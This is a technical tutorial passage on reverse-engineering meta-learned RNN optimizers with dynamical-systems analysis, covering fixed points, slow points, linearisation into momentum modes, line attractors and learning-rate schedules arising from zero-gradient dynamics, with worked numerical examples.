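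A sensible tolerance depends on how long the optimizer runs, as a discrete-time version shows, in which h becomes h + r + h² at each step. With r = 0.0001, the lowest q is 5 × 10⁻⁹, at h = 0, and h takes about 310 steps to get from −0.5 to 0.5. An optimizer that runs for 200 steps could spend its whole run in that range, yet a tolerance of 10⁻¹² on q would exclude the slow point. With r = 0.01, the lowest q is 5 × 10⁻⁵ and the passage takes about 27 steps, so treating the slow point as a fixed point would be misleading. Meta-training on 200-step runs doesn't reward staying put for 10,000 steps, so an exact fixed point may have no advantage over a slow point.

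Slow points occur in the 2021 optimizers. For linear regression, the Rosenbrock function and two moons, Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that the state converged to a single fixed point at zero gradient, with approximate fixed points along a line around it. One slow mode is enough to produce such a line. If its eigenvalue is 0.99, a state 0.1 away from the fixed point along that mode moves by 0.001 per step and has a q of 5 × 10⁻⁷. On MNIST, the states instead settled at different points along a curve. The paper calls all these points approximate and does not state how small q had to be, so some may be slow points that would drift over a longer run.

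### The flip-flop test

Finding a fixed point does not prove that the network uses it. Sussillo and Barak tested whether a network used its fixed points by training 1,000 units to store three bits, each either +1 or −1. Each bit had its own input, which occasionally delivered a brief pulse of +1 or −1. The network had to set the bit to the pulse's value and leave the other two bits unchanged. It therefore had to hold eight memories, one for each combination of the three bits.

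The researchers ran the network through all the transitions between memories, picked 600 of the resulting states at random, and minimised q from each with the inputs off. They found 26 distinct fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each memory. Sixteen were saddles with one unstable direction, and the other two had four. When they started the network slightly to either side of one of the sixteen saddles along its unstable direction, it moved to one of two memories.

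This suggests that the saddles control the switches, and Sussillo and Barak checked it for the switch from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1). They started the network in the first memory and applied pulses that increased gradually from 0 to the normal size of 1. Small pulses pushed the state part of the way before it fell back. Larger pulses brought it closer to the saddle before it returned, until a slightly larger one carried it across to the second memory. The saddle therefore marks the threshold between keeping a bit and flipping it. Running the network until it settled would have found the eight memories but not this threshold.

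The experiment covered one transition. The two points with four unstable directions had no obvious use, and some pairs of memories had more than one saddle between them. Nobody designed this network, so it may contain structures its task does not require. An analyst of a learned optimizer needs the same kind of intervention before claiming that a fixed point matters.

Golub and Sussillo found the same pattern in another kind of network, an LSTM with only 16 units. Trained on the same task, it again had eight attractors with saddles between them. The learned optimizers for the first three tasks of the 2021 study have a simpler arrangement. Each always returns to one attractor, so it has no memories to switch between.

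### How complete the search can be

You can verify a fixed point by applying F once and checking that the state doesn't change, but ruling out others is much harder. Katz and Reggia developed an alternative search that shows how much the usual one can miss.

Katz and Reggia (2016), in *Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers*, follow a curve through the state space. They choose a direction c and consider all states whose movement in one step is parallel to c (equal to αc for some number α). For a network with N units, this gives N equations in N + 1 unknowns (the state and α), so the solutions usually form a curve, which they call a directional fiber. Every fixed point lies on it, because a state that doesn't move satisfies the equations with α = 0.

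For example, if c points along x₁ in the two-variable system with the saddle at (0, 0), the movement is parallel to c wherever dx₂/dt is zero, which is the line x₂ = x₁/2. All three fixed points lie on this line, at x₁ = −1, 0 and 1. An algorithm that follows the line and records each place where α changes sign finds both attractors and the saddle from one starting point.

In a larger network the fiber bends, so the algorithm steps along its tangent and then uses Newton's method to return to the curve. Katz and Reggia derive a step length that prevents the algorithm from jumping to another part of the fiber, provided the weight matrix is invertible. But a fiber can consist of several disconnected curves, and following one misses the fixed points on the others.

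Katz and Reggia compared following the fiber with searching for minima of the speed from many starts. On one network of 64 units, following the fiber found 694 fixed points that the minimisation missed, and the minimisation found 476 that the fiber missed, so the network had at least 1,170 fixed points. They considered whether rounding errors might have made them reject genuine fixed points from the minimisation. Even on the most generous assumption, this could account for only 86 points.

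Random networks can have far more fixed points. Stubenrauch, Keup and colleagues calculated their number and location in a standard model of a recurrent network with random connections in *Fixed point geometry in chaotic neural networks* (2025), and give the details in an earlier preprint, *The Distribution of Unstable Fixed Points in Chaotic Neural Networks* (2022). When the connections are strong enough to make the network chaotic, the expected number of fixed points grows exponentially with the number of units, and in large networks all of them are unstable. For N units with very strong connections and no input, their formula gives roughly e^(0.26N) fixed points. That is about 10²⁹ for 256 units, too many for any search to list. For a network of 100 units with weaker connections, they restarted a numerical solver from random states until it found almost nothing new, and collected about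 40,000 fixed points.

A learned optimizer whose state reliably settles down is not chaotic, so these numbers do not apply to it directly. But the absence of chaos does not guarantee a simple set of fixed points. Stubenrauch and colleagues found that when the random network receives strong constant inputs, there is a range of connection strengths at which it has exponentially many fixed points but is not chaotic.

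They also found that the fixed points lie closer to the origin than the trajectories do, on a separate thin shell. Even so, a linear approximation at the nearest fixed point predicted the network's velocity with an average correlation of about 0.5. A fixed point can therefore influence trajectories that never reach it, so its distance from a recorded trajectory is not by itself a good reason to ignore it.

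For some architectures, a complete list of fixed points is possible. If every unit uses a ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged, the state space divides into regions according to which units are on. The network is exactly linear inside each region, so solving one system of linear equations gives the only candidate for an isolated fixed point, and the analyst then checks that the solution lies inside the region. But N units can create 2ᴺ regions, too many to check one by one when N is large. *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues, 2023) searches the regions heuristically from random starts. Each solution is exact, and the algorithm is many orders of magnitude faster than trying every region, but it can miss some fixed points.

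Their algorithm also finds cycles, in which the state visits several values in turn and then repeats. A search for low q misses these because the state never stops moving. For a learned optimizer, an analyst could look for cycles of length two by minimising ½|F(F(h, g*), g*) − h|² and then discarding the ordinary fixed points, which also make this expression zero.

Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data*, prove that a complete search is feasible if the matrix of connection weights also has a low rank R. The fixed points of such a network lie in a space of R dimensions, however many units it has. Each ReLU unit divides this space with one flat boundary. At rank 2 the space is a plane, which N boundaries divide into at most 1 + N + N(N − 1)/2 regions. With 256 units, the analyst solves at most 32,897 systems of two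 equations, one per region, compared with 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) regions in the general case. For a fixed rank, the number of systems grows only as a power of N, and solving them all is guaranteed to find every fixed point.

This guarantee does not cover the GRUs in the 2021 study, because their gates and tanh functions are curved and their weight matrices have no rank restriction. Someone who needed a complete list of fixed points could meta-train a low-rank ReLU optimizer instead, though it might perform somewhat worse.

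For a GRU, the analyst can only search from a sample of starting states, which may miss some fixed points. If the minimiser reaches a fixed point from 0.5% of the starting states, the chance that 600 independent starts all miss it is 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or about 5%. Repeating the search until no new points appear makes such a miss less likely, but it cannot find a fixed point that the minimiser does not reach from any of the recorded states. To search places that the optimizer did not visit, the analyst can add noise to the starting states, which RNNToolkit offers as an option, or draw some of them at random from the whole range between −1 and 1.

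The same limit applies to the claim that three of the 2021 optimizers each have a single global fixed point. Maheswaranathan and colleagues tested them on problems from the same distribution as the training problems, and for each one, all the states converged to the same place. This is good evidence for problems of that kind. On a different kind of problem, larger or more persistent gradients could drive the state into a region that none of these runs entered, and it might settle somewhere else when the gradients fade. Before using the optimizer on such a problem, the analyst should record states from runs on it and repeat the search.

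## Linearising around a fixed point to recover momentum

A fixed point at zero gradient shows only where the optimizer's state settles. To find out how the optimizer uses the gradients it receives on the way, the analyst replaces the transition map F near the fixed point with a linear approximation. The approximation separates into modes, and each mode follows the same equation as momentum.

### The derivation

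Let h* be the fixed point and d = h − h* the displacement of the state from it. When d and the gradient g are small, a first-order Taylor expansion of F gives

d(k+1) = J d(k) + b g(k)

Here J is the Jacobian, and b is the vector of derivatives of the next state with respect to the gradient, so one unit of gradient displaces the state by b. The analyst computes both at h* and zero gradient, usually by automatic differentiation.

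For a GRU with 256 units, this is a set of 256 coupled equations, because each number in the next state depends on all the numbers in the current one. Eigenvectors uncouple them. The eigenvectors introduced earlier are right eigenvectors, which satisfy J r_j = λ_j r_j. If J has a full set of them, any displacement d is a sum v₁r₁ + v₂r₂ + …, where v_j is the amount of mode j. Each mode also has a left eigenvector l_j, which satisfies l_jᵀJ = λ_j l_jᵀ. If it is scaled so that l_j·r_j = 1, the amount of its mode is v_j = l_j·d. In practice, the analyst puts the right eigenvectors into the columns of a matrix and inverts it, and the rows of the inverse are the left eigenvectors.

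Multiplying the linear equation by l_j gives

v_j(k+1) = λ_j v_j(k) + (l_j·b) g(k)

No other mode appears in this equation. In momentum, the stored sum m becomes βm + g, so the eigenvalue λ_j has taken the place of β, and the gradient enters with a weight of l_j·b instead of 1. The appendix to *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* derives the same result. (It prints v + v* in one step where v − v* is correct, but the slip only affects a constant.)

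The readout w then turns the state into a change of the parameter, w·h* + w·d(k+1). The constant w·h* has to be close to zero, or the parameter would keep moving after the optimizer had come to rest. The other term is the sum of (w·r_j)v_j(k+1) over all modes. A gradient g adds (l_j·b)g to mode j when it arrives, and every later step multiplies that amount by λ_j. Its effect on the update m steps later is therefore

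g × (c₁λ₁ᵐ + c₂λ₂ᵐ + …), where c_j = (w·r_j)(l_j·b)

The bracket equals w·Jᵐb, so the analyst can check it without computing eigenvectors. Momentum with learning rate α and decay β has a single mode, with λ = β and c = −α. In general, −c_j is the learning rate of mode j and λ_j is its decay.

The weight c_j multiplies l_j·b by w·r_j because a mode matters only if gradients excite it and it moves the parameter. The product also does not depend on the length chosen for the eigenvectors, which is arbitrary. Doubling r_j doubles w·r_j, but the condition l_j·r_j = 1 then halves l_j and therefore l_j·b, so c_j stays the same. The 2021 appendix uses l_j·b alone as the learning rate of a mode, and this number depends on how the software scales the eigenvectors.

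### A worked example

Suppose the state has two numbers, J has rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0, 0.2), b = (1, 0.7) and w = (−0.01, 0). The first number behaves much like momentum's stored sum, except that each step also adds a tenth of the second number to it. Only the first number changes the parameter directly.

| | Slow mode | Fast mode |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue λ | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Right eigenvector r | (1, 0) | (1, −7) |
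| Left eigenvector l | (1, 1/7) | (0, −1/7) |
| w·r | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| l·b | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| c | −0.011 | +0.001 |

A gradient of 1 changes the parameter by −0.011 + 0.001 = −0.0100 when it arrives. One step later, its effect is −0.011 × 0.9 + 0.001 × 0.2 = −0.0097. Direct calculation gives the same value, since Jb = (0.97, 0.14) and w·Jb = −0.0097.

The effects of this one gradient add up to −0.011/(1 − 0.9) + 0.001/(1 − 0.2) = −0.10875. If the gradient stays at 1, the updates approach this same value. Leaving out the fast mode overstates the first response by 10% but the long-run total by only about 1%, so the optimizer is close to momentum with a learning rate of 0.011 and a β of 0.9.

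Many software libraries scale right eigenvectors to length 1. With this scaling, the fast mode's r is about (0.14, −0.99) and its l·b is −0.71, compared with 1.1 for the slow mode. Comparing l·b therefore makes the fast mode look almost two thirds as strong as the slow one, although it is one eleventh as strong when measured by c, whatever the scaling.

### What the linear account predicts for the update curve

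The linear approximation also predicts how the update function changes near the fixed point. If the state lies at a distance s from h* along mode j, the update is approximately

Δx(g) = w·h* + λ_j s(w·r_j) + (w·b)g

Moving along the mode shifts the whole curve up or down, just as changing momentum's stored sum does. The curve's slope is w·b, the sum of all the c_j, and does not depend on s. In the worked example, the effective learning rate at the fixed point is therefore 0.01, although the slow mode's own learning rate is 0.011.

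The linear approximation cannot represent a change in the slope of the update curve, because that requires a product of the displacement and the gradient, and a first-order expansion drops such products. For example, Adam can be linearised at rest, with both running averages at zero and the smooth denominator √(v + ε²). The gradient enters v only as g², whose derivative is zero at g = 0, and the update does not depend on v when m is zero. The mode for v therefore has an eigenvalue of 0.999 and a c of exactly 0, so the linear approximation of Adam is plain momentum. An analyst who finds a slow mode with a c near zero should then move the state along it and plot the update curve again.

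### Momentum in the four learned optimizers

For linear regression, the Rosenbrock function and two moons, the 2021 study found one or two modes that seemed to account for the dynamics around the single fixed point. The line of approximate fixed points described earlier runs along the slow direction. Moving the state along that line shifted the update curve vertically, as the formula above predicts for a momentum mode. The eigenvalues and the curves are separate measurements of the same network, so their agreement is better evidence of momentum than a slow eigenvalue alone.

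The MNIST optimizer differed in having no single dominant mode. The researchers computed the Jacobian at one point on its curve of fixed points and reported that the other points gave similar results. The first mode, with an eigenvalue of about 1, pointed along this curve, and moving along it changed the effective learning rate. Modes two to four, and some beyond them, shifted the update curve vertically. The researchers concluded that this optimizer uses several momentum timescales at once.

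The MNIST ranking is less certain than the existence of several slow modes, because the ranking uses the learning rates l_j·b. If w·r_j varies widely between modes, ranking them by c_j could give a different order.

### The optimizer that matched tuned momentum

The strongest evidence comes from another optimizer for linear regression, which matched the performance of tuned momentum. Each test problem was a quadratic function of five parameters, so every run traced five paths through the state space, one per parameter. All the paths converged to one fixed point, and a single principal component explained nearly all the variance of the states.

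At the fixed point, one eigenvalue was well separated from the rest. Its mode had a slow decay and a large learning rate, and both values matched the best settings the researchers found by tuning momentum directly. The match in decay is more reliable, because the learning rate again depends on how the eigenvectors are scaled. But the mode run by itself behaved almost exactly like the full optimizer, which would not happen if its actual effect on the parameter were wrong.

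The researchers could also derive the best settings analytically. The classical result for a quadratic loss with curvatures between μ and L is that momentum converges fastest in the long run with

α = 4/(√L + √μ)² and β = ((√L − √μ)/(√L + √μ))²

For curvatures from 0.001 to 1, this gives α ≈ 3.76 and β ≈ 0.88. Gradient descent without momentum diverges on the same loss at any learning rate above 2. The optimizer received neither these formulas nor the curvatures, so meta-training must have found the settings through their effect on the loss.

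To see how the mode formed, the researchers extracted the learning rate and decay of every mode at intervals during meta-training, from the random initial weights to the trained network. By the end, the leading mode matched the analytical optimum. The other modes remained in the network, but the optimizer used only the leading one. With still more meta-training, the optimizer eventually beat momentum, so pure momentum may have been an intermediate stage of learning.

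A simpler model may explain why one eigenvalue separates from the others. In *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks*, Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues (2025) worked out how a linear network learns to keep a sum of random inputs that decays exponentially, as momentum does. They started from small random weights and trained the input, recurrent and readout weights.

First, the input and readout directions, which correspond to the two factors of c_j, align and grow. A larger readout weight makes strengthening the input more useful, and vice versa. The recurrent weights grow along the same direction, and one eigenvalue separates from the bulk of the spectrum. Training then adjusts that eigenvalue until the memory has the target length. The loss stays nearly flat for a while and then drops sharply. When the target was a damped oscillation, a pair of complex eigenvalues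 emerged instead.

With large initial weights, by contrast, the network already contains many modes, and training can recombine them while barely changing the recurrent weights, so no eigenvalue has to leave the bulk. A learned optimizer differs from both versions of the model because its gates are nonlinear, it isn't given a target memory, and its updates affect the gradients it later receives. Bordelon and colleagues therefore plausibly explain the momentum mode but do not derive it.

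### Several timescales at once

A linearised optimizer with several important modes resembles the method Lucas, Sun and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Aggregated Momentum*. Their method keeps several momentum sums with different decays and updates the parameter with their average. The default decays are 0, 0.9 and 0.99.

Under a steady gradient, a momentum sum grows to 1/(1 − β) times the gradient, so these three sums reach 1, 10 and 100 times its size. Each sum contributes a third of the immediate response, but the slowest eventually provides about 90% of the movement. If the parameter then crosses a minimum and the gradient reverses, the slowest sum keeps pushing the parameter onwards, while the faster ones soon change direction and slow it down. This damping let Lucas and colleagues use decays as high as 0.999, at which ordinary momentum tends to oscillate. On an autoencoder for MNIST,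 with settings chosen on validation data, aggregated momentum had a test loss of 2.96, compared with 3.13 for Nesterov's method and 3.45 for ordinary momentum.

That experiment makes it plausible that several timescales would also help an optimizer meta-trained on MNIST. The learned version is more general than aggregated momentum because each mode has its own positive or negative weight c_j and can have a complex eigenvalue.

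Nesterov's method fits the same description. Lucas and colleagues showed that it combines plain gradient descent and momentum, if one tracks the look-ahead position where it computes gradients. It therefore has one mode with eigenvalue 0 and another with eigenvalue β, and an analyst who keeps only the slow mode would mistake it for ordinary momentum. A trained GRU usually has many modes with eigenvalues near zero, and although each may have a small c_j, together they can produce a strong immediate response.

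Recent optimizers for language models also combine timescales. *The AdEMAMix Optimizer* (2024) adds a second, much slower running average to the usual fast one, because raising β in a single average makes the optimizer too insensitive to recent gradients. *How Multi-Timescale Memory Cools Optimization* (Graldi, Orvieto and Koloskova, 2026) describes such methods by the weights they give to past inputs. For AdEMAMix, these weights are a sum of two decaying exponentials. This description is approximate because AdEMAMix, like Adam, divides its averages by a number that changes over time.

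The table lists the eigenvalues and weights an analyst would find for each method. Here α is the learning rate and κ is the strength of the slow average in AdEMAMix.

| Method | Eigenvalues | Weights c |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0 | −α |
| Momentum | β | −α |
| Nesterov's method | 0 and β | −α and −αβ |
| Aggregated momentum | 0, 0.9 and 0.99 | −α/3 each |
| AdEMAMix, on normalised gradients | β_fast and β_slow | −α(1 − β_fast) and −ακ(1 − β_slow) |

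A slow mode can have a small weight but a large total effect, so the analyst should compare modes over the length of a run. A mode with an eigenvalue of 0.9 and a c of −0.1 has a total effect of −1, as does one with an eigenvalue of 0.9999 and a c of −0.0001. But the second mode produces only 2% of its total effect in 200 steps. It would hardly affect the optimizers in the 2021 study, while in a run of 100,000 steps it would matter as much as the first.

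Graldi and colleagues measured a large effect of this kind when training a language model with 124 million parameters. Late in training, the slow average and its overlap with the fast one accounted for only about 5% of the squared size of each update. However, the weights grew to about six times the size they reached with AdamW, because many small pushes in similar directions add up. In networks with normalisation layers, the same step turns a larger weight vector by a smaller angle, so the slow average acted like a gradual reduction of the learning rate. When the researchers gave AdamW the same weight growth, it recovered most of AdEMAMix's advantage. The size of c_j would not have shown the weight growth or its effect on training.

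### Oscillation and temporary growth

The 2021 appendix uses the magnitude of each eigenvalue as its momentum timescale. For a positive real eigenvalue, the magnitude fully describes the decay, but a complex pair also has an angle, which sets how fast the mode rotates.

For example, suppose a pair of complex eigenvalues has magnitude 0.9 and angles of ±30 degrees, and each has a weight of −0.005. The effect of a gradient of 1 after m steps is −0.01 × 0.9ᵐ × cos(30°m). It starts at −0.01 and reaches zero after three steps. From the fourth step to the eighth it is positive, so the old gradient pushes the parameter in the opposite direction. The total effect is about −0.009, roughly one eleventh of the −0.1 produced by a real eigenvalue of 0.9 with the same initial response. Describing both as momentum with β = 0.9 would hide this difference.

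Ordinary momentum can also oscillate, but through feedback from the loss. *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (2026) reviews this for linear regression, where the combined system of optimizer and loss can have complex eigenvalues. Their magnitude is √β, whatever the learning rate and curvature. The Jacobian of momentum alone has a single real eigenvalue, β. Complex eigenvalues in a learned optimizer's own Jacobian therefore describe oscillation that would occur even without feedback from the loss.

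Eigenvalues can also be misleading about the first few steps. A matrix is normal if it has a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to each other. A normal matrix with all eigenvalues below 1 in magnitude shrinks a displacement at every step. A non-normal matrix with eigenvalues in the same range can make the displacement grow before it shrinks. *Non-normal Recurrent Neural Network (nnRNN)* (2019) points out that a normal and a non-normal matrix with the same eigenvalues have equivalent long-term behaviour but can differ greatly in the short term.

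Changing the numbers in the worked example makes the effect large. Let J have rows (0.9, 5) and (0, 0.8), with b = (0, 1) and w = (−0.01, 0). A gradient of 1 displaces the state by 1, and the displacement grows to about 13.5 over the next six steps before it fades. The slow mode has c = −0.5 and the fast mode has c = +0.5. These cancel when the gradient arrives, so it has no immediate effect on the parameter. The response then grows to about −0.135 at the sixth step. Keeping only the slow mode would predict an immediate response of −0.5.

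Large weights of opposite sign thus suggest that the modes can't usefully be treated as separate. The problem gets worse as eigenvalues approach each other and their eigenvectors become nearly parallel. If two eigenvectors coincide, J no longer has a full set of eigenvectors, and the response contains terms such as mλᵐ.

*Different eigenvalue distributions encode the same temporal tasks in recurrent neural networks* (2020) found that the recurrent weight matrices of its trained networks were non-normal enough for temporary amplification. It measured non-normality using Henrici's departure from normality, which compares the sum of a matrix's squared entries with the sum of its squared eigenvalue magnitudes. The two sums are equal for a normal matrix. They are 0.86 and 0.85 in the first worked example, and 26.45 and 1.45 in the second.

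A more direct test is whether any displacement can grow. *Coding with transient trajectories in recurrent neural networks* (2018) tests this for linear networks in continuous time, using the eigenvalues of the symmetric part of the connectivity matrix (the average of the matrix and its transpose). An optimizer moves in discrete steps, so the analyst can instead use the largest singular value of J, which is the most that one step can multiply a displacement's length. It is about 0.91 in the first example, so no displacement grows, and about 5.1 in the second, so some do. Plotting w·Jᵐb for the first 20 or so values of m shows whether this growth affects the parameter.

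### Eigenvalues of magnitude 1 and line attractors

Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) explain in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* that the Hartman–Grobman theorem provides the theoretical support for linearising. The theorem applies to hyperbolic fixed points, which in a discrete-time system are those where no eigenvalue has magnitude 1. The standard version for such systems also requires that no eigenvalue is zero. Near a fixed point that meets these conditions, a continuous change of coordinates turns the paths of the nonlinear system into those of its linear approximation, so if the point is an attractor or a saddle in one system, it is the same in the other.

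This guarantee covers only the type of behaviour. The change of coordinates may distort distances, so the theorem does not guarantee that the values of c_j are accurate away from the fixed point. The theorem also assumes a constant gradient, whereas a working optimizer receives a new one at each step.

When an eigenvalue has magnitude 1, the linear approximation can get even the type of behaviour wrong. For example, the updates h → h − h³ and h → h + h³ both have a fixed point at 0 with an eigenvalue of 1, so the linear approximation predicts that h never changes in either system. But because of the cubic term, which the approximation discards, an h that starts at 0.1 falls to about 0.045 in 200 steps under the first update and passes 1 in under 60 steps under the second.

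A continuous line of fixed points always falls in this gap, because a state moved from one fixed point to a neighbouring one stays there, which makes the eigenvalue along the line 1. If the state also returns to the line from either side, the line is called a line attractor. The curve of fixed points in the MNIST optimizer is approximately a line attractor, and the 2021 appendix identifies its first mode with the eigenvalue on the unit circle (the complex numbers of magnitude 1).

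Exact line attractors are fragile. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, give an example with two variables in continuous time. Where both are positive and their sum is near 1, it reads

dx₁/dt = 1 − x₁ − x₂

dx₂/dt = 1 − x₁ − x₂

Every point on the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 is fixed. The eigenvalues are −2 across the line and 0 along it. An eigenvalue of 0 in continuous time corresponds to 1 for an optimizer. Weakening each variable's influence on the other by 1%, so that the first equation has −0.99x₂ and the second −0.99x₁, changes the eigenvalue along the line to −0.01 and leaves only one fixed point. Strengthening the influence by 1% instead changes that eigenvalue to +0.01. The remaining point on the line is then a saddle, with a stable fixed point at either end.

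These three systems behave quite differently over a long time, but they are hard to tell apart over 10 units of time because drift along the former line of fixed points takes about 100 units to change a displacement substantially. Ságodi and colleagues use a theorem about persistent manifolds to show that this slow drift is general. If a smooth system has a bounded line of fixed points and attracts nearby states strongly enough from the sides, a small change to the system leaves an attracting curve close to the original line, and the state moves slowly along it.

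When an optimizer runs for 200 steps, a displacement shrinks by 2% with an eigenvalue of 0.9999 and grows by 2% with one of 1.0001, so the exact eigenvalue matters little. Smith and colleagues likewise remark that fixed points that the theorem does not cover have not caused major problems in practice. They trained a 100-unit GRU to remember three bits, jointly with a linear approximation of the GRU. At each of its eight memories, the GRU typically had two or three eigenvalues within 0.025 of 1.

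The best-studied line attractor in a trained network does something close to what momentum does. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues analysed networks that read a review word by word and judge whether it is positive or negative. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, they found about 500 approximate fixed points along a curve. Positive words moved the state one way along the curve, negative words moved it the other way, and neutral words had little effect, so the state's position on the curve was a running total of the evidence.

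The linear approximation uses the same formula as for an optimizer, with words as inputs instead of gradients. The leading left eigenvector determines how far each word moves the state along the slow mode, and it separated positive from negative words. The leading right eigenvector gives the direction of that movement, and it pointed along the curve of fixed points. The curve was aligned with the readout, so both factors of c_j were large for this mode.

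Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues converted each eigenvalue into a memory length using the time constant 1/|ln|λ||, the number of steps a displacement takes to fall to 37% of its original size. The time constant was on the order of 1,000 words for the slowest mode and 100 for the next two, and the average review had about 175 words. With these time constants, about 84% of the first word's effect on the slowest mode remains at the end of an average review, compared with about 17% for the next two. An eigenvalue of 0.9, typical of momentum, has a time constant of only 9.5 steps.

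The classifier and the optimizer differ in memory length because they use their readouts differently. The classifier reads out its running total once, at the end, so it benefits from keeping all of it. An optimizer adds its readout to the parameter at every step. If a mode with an eigenvalue of 1 had a non-zero w·r_j, old gradients would keep moving the parameter forever, even after the gradient had reached zero. The slow mode of the MNIST optimizer avoids this if its w·r_j is zero, because it can then change the response to later gradients without moving the parameter by itself.

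The classifier also shows that an analyst who studies only the slowest mode can miss part of the computation. In the follow-up study, *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, shuffling the words of each review lowered a GRU's accuracy by about 4 percentage points, although a running total does not depend on word order. The missing mechanism involved words such as "not" and "extremely", which pushed the state off the line for 5 to 10 steps and changed the effect of the words that arrived during that time. These excursions did not appear in the first two principal components. The researchers found them by looking for words that changed the network's sensitivity to later input.

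In a learned optimizer, the corresponding quantity is b, the sensitivity of the state to the gradient. The linear approximation holds b constant at its value at the fixed point h*. An analyst can test that assumption by recomputing b at states recorded shortly after unusually large gradients. If b is very different at those states, the optimizer's response to a gradient depends on the gradients just before it, which a sum of momentum modes cannot describe.

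## Running the optimizer on zero gradients

An optimizer's response to gradients can also change while the gradients are zero. Meta-training sets the starting state of the 2021 optimizers, and this state isn't necessarily a fixed point. If it isn't, the state moves until it reaches one, and the effective learning rate may change along the way. This motion at zero gradient, called the optimizer's autonomous dynamics, can act as a learning-rate schedule (a planned change of the learning rate during training). Hand-written schedules often raise the rate during a short warm-up and then lower it.

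### The procedure

1. Set the state to the trained starting state h(0).
2. Apply h(k+1) = F(h(k), 0) for as many steps as a meta-training run, which was 200 in the 2021 study.
3. At each recorded state, compute the effective learning rate by automatic differentiation.
4. Record w·h(k+1) as well, which is how far the parameter moves at each step.

The test needs no target problem. One run covers every parameter, because all parameters share the same transition map and the same starting state.

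### Moving the state without moving the parameter

The parameter stays still only if every state after h(0) is orthogonal to the readout (w·h = 0). The readout never acts on h(0) itself. This is a single linear condition, so a state of 256 numbers can still move in 255 dimensions, and its position there can affect how the optimizer responds to later gradients.

Neuroscientists use the same idea. In *Constraints on neural redundancy*, a linear map turns ten numbers that summarise neural activity into the two components of a cursor's velocity. Activity can therefore change in eight dimensions without affecting the cursor. *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* uses this idea to model how the motor cortex could prepare a movement without starting it. In the basic model, activity early in preparation briefly changed in dimensions that do affect movement, which would make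 the hand drift. Adding a penalty on premature movement prevented this.

The 2021 meta-training had no such penalty, but it discouraged drift indirectly. All parameters start from the same state, so any drift pushes them all in the same direction, whatever the problem. This is harmful if solutions are equally likely to lie on either side of the starting point. But on the Rosenbrock function, the minimum is always at (1, 1), while the starting values of x average 0. A small upward drift in x would help there, so the analyst should measure the drift rather than assume it is zero.

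*Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* reports that the zero-gradient path is orthogonal to the readout, but gives no figure for how closely. A suitable measure comes from Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2023), in *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*:

ρ = w·h / (|w||h|)

This correlation is 0 for orthogonal vectors and ±1 for parallel ones. A randomly chosen direction in 256 dimensions typically has a correlation of about 0.06 with the readout, so a value of 0.05 would not show that meta-training had affected the correlation. The parameter moves by ρ|w||h|, which can be large even when ρ is small if the readout weights are large. Adding up the drift over the run and comparing it with how far parameters move in real training is therefore a better test. A drift of 0.001 per step comes to 0.2 after 200 steps, which is a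 lot for a network weight that starts near 0.1.

A plot of principal components can't replace this test, because it ignores the readout. Schuessler and colleagues trained recurrent networks to produce a rotating signal. With small readout weights, the two largest principal components of the network state reproduced the output almost perfectly (R² = 0.99), but with large readout weights they reproduced almost none of it (R² = 0.005).

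### Why a schedule needs nonlinear terms

The linear approximation would show any schedule as a flat line, because its slope is always w·b. To restore the missing products of the gradient and the displacement d, let M be the matrix of derivatives of b with respect to the state. For small displacements, the slope is then w·b + w·Md. Without gradients, each mode in d fades by its own eigenvalue, so

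slope at step k = w·b + Σ (w·M r_j) v_j(0) λ_jᵏ

Here v_j(0) is the amount of mode j in the starting state. If the eigenvalues are distinct and non-zero, the path stays orthogonal to the readout only if w·r_j is zero for every mode that is present. This condition does not restrict w·M r_j, so a mode can leave the parameter unchanged and still change the slope. A GRU can easily produce this effect because its gates multiply a candidate state that depends on the gradient.

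A state of three numbers is enough for a warm-up followed by a decay. At each step:

- p becomes 0.99p
- q becomes 0.9q
- u becomes −0.1(1 + p + q)g

The readout depends only on u, and the starting values are p = 1, q = −1 and u = 0. After k steps with zero gradients, p + q equals s(k) = 0.99ᵏ − 0.9ᵏ, and the effective learning rate is 0.1(1 + s(k)).

| Step k | s(k) | Effective learning rate |
|---|---|---|
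| 0 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.136 |
| 25 | 0.71 | 0.171 |
| 50 | 0.60 | 0.160 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.137 |
| 200 | 0.13 | 0.113 |

The rate rises while the negative term 0.9ᵏ fades, peaks near step 25, and then falls slowly with 0.99ᵏ. Both modes shrink throughout, and the parameter never moves because u stays at zero. Linearising at the fixed point (0, 0, 0) removes the products pg and qg and leaves plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1, plus two modes with no effect.

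A rise and fall does not prove that there are two modes, because a single mode can also produce one. If the slope depended on v − v² for a single mode v = 0.97ᵏ, it would start at its final value, peak near step 23 and then return to that value. The analyst can test the two-mode explanation by removing the fast mode from the starting state. In the example above, setting q to zero makes the rate start at 0.2 and only fall.

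### Schedules in the 2021 optimizers

Maheswaranathan and colleagues ran this test on all four optimizers. They found clear schedules for linear regression and MNIST, both with a warm-up and a decay, but none for the Rosenbrock function or two moons.

The researchers do not explain why the tasks differ. On the Rosenbrock function, runs start all over a grid, some in the valley and some high on its sides, so the step number is a poor guide to the best learning rate. This does not explain the two moons result, because every run there starts from a freshly initialised network, as on MNIST. Noisy gradients are a common reason to lower the learning rate late in training, but they do not explain the schedule learned on linear regression, because only MNIST has them. The researchers analysed one optimizer per task, so chance in meta-training may also have contributed to the difference.

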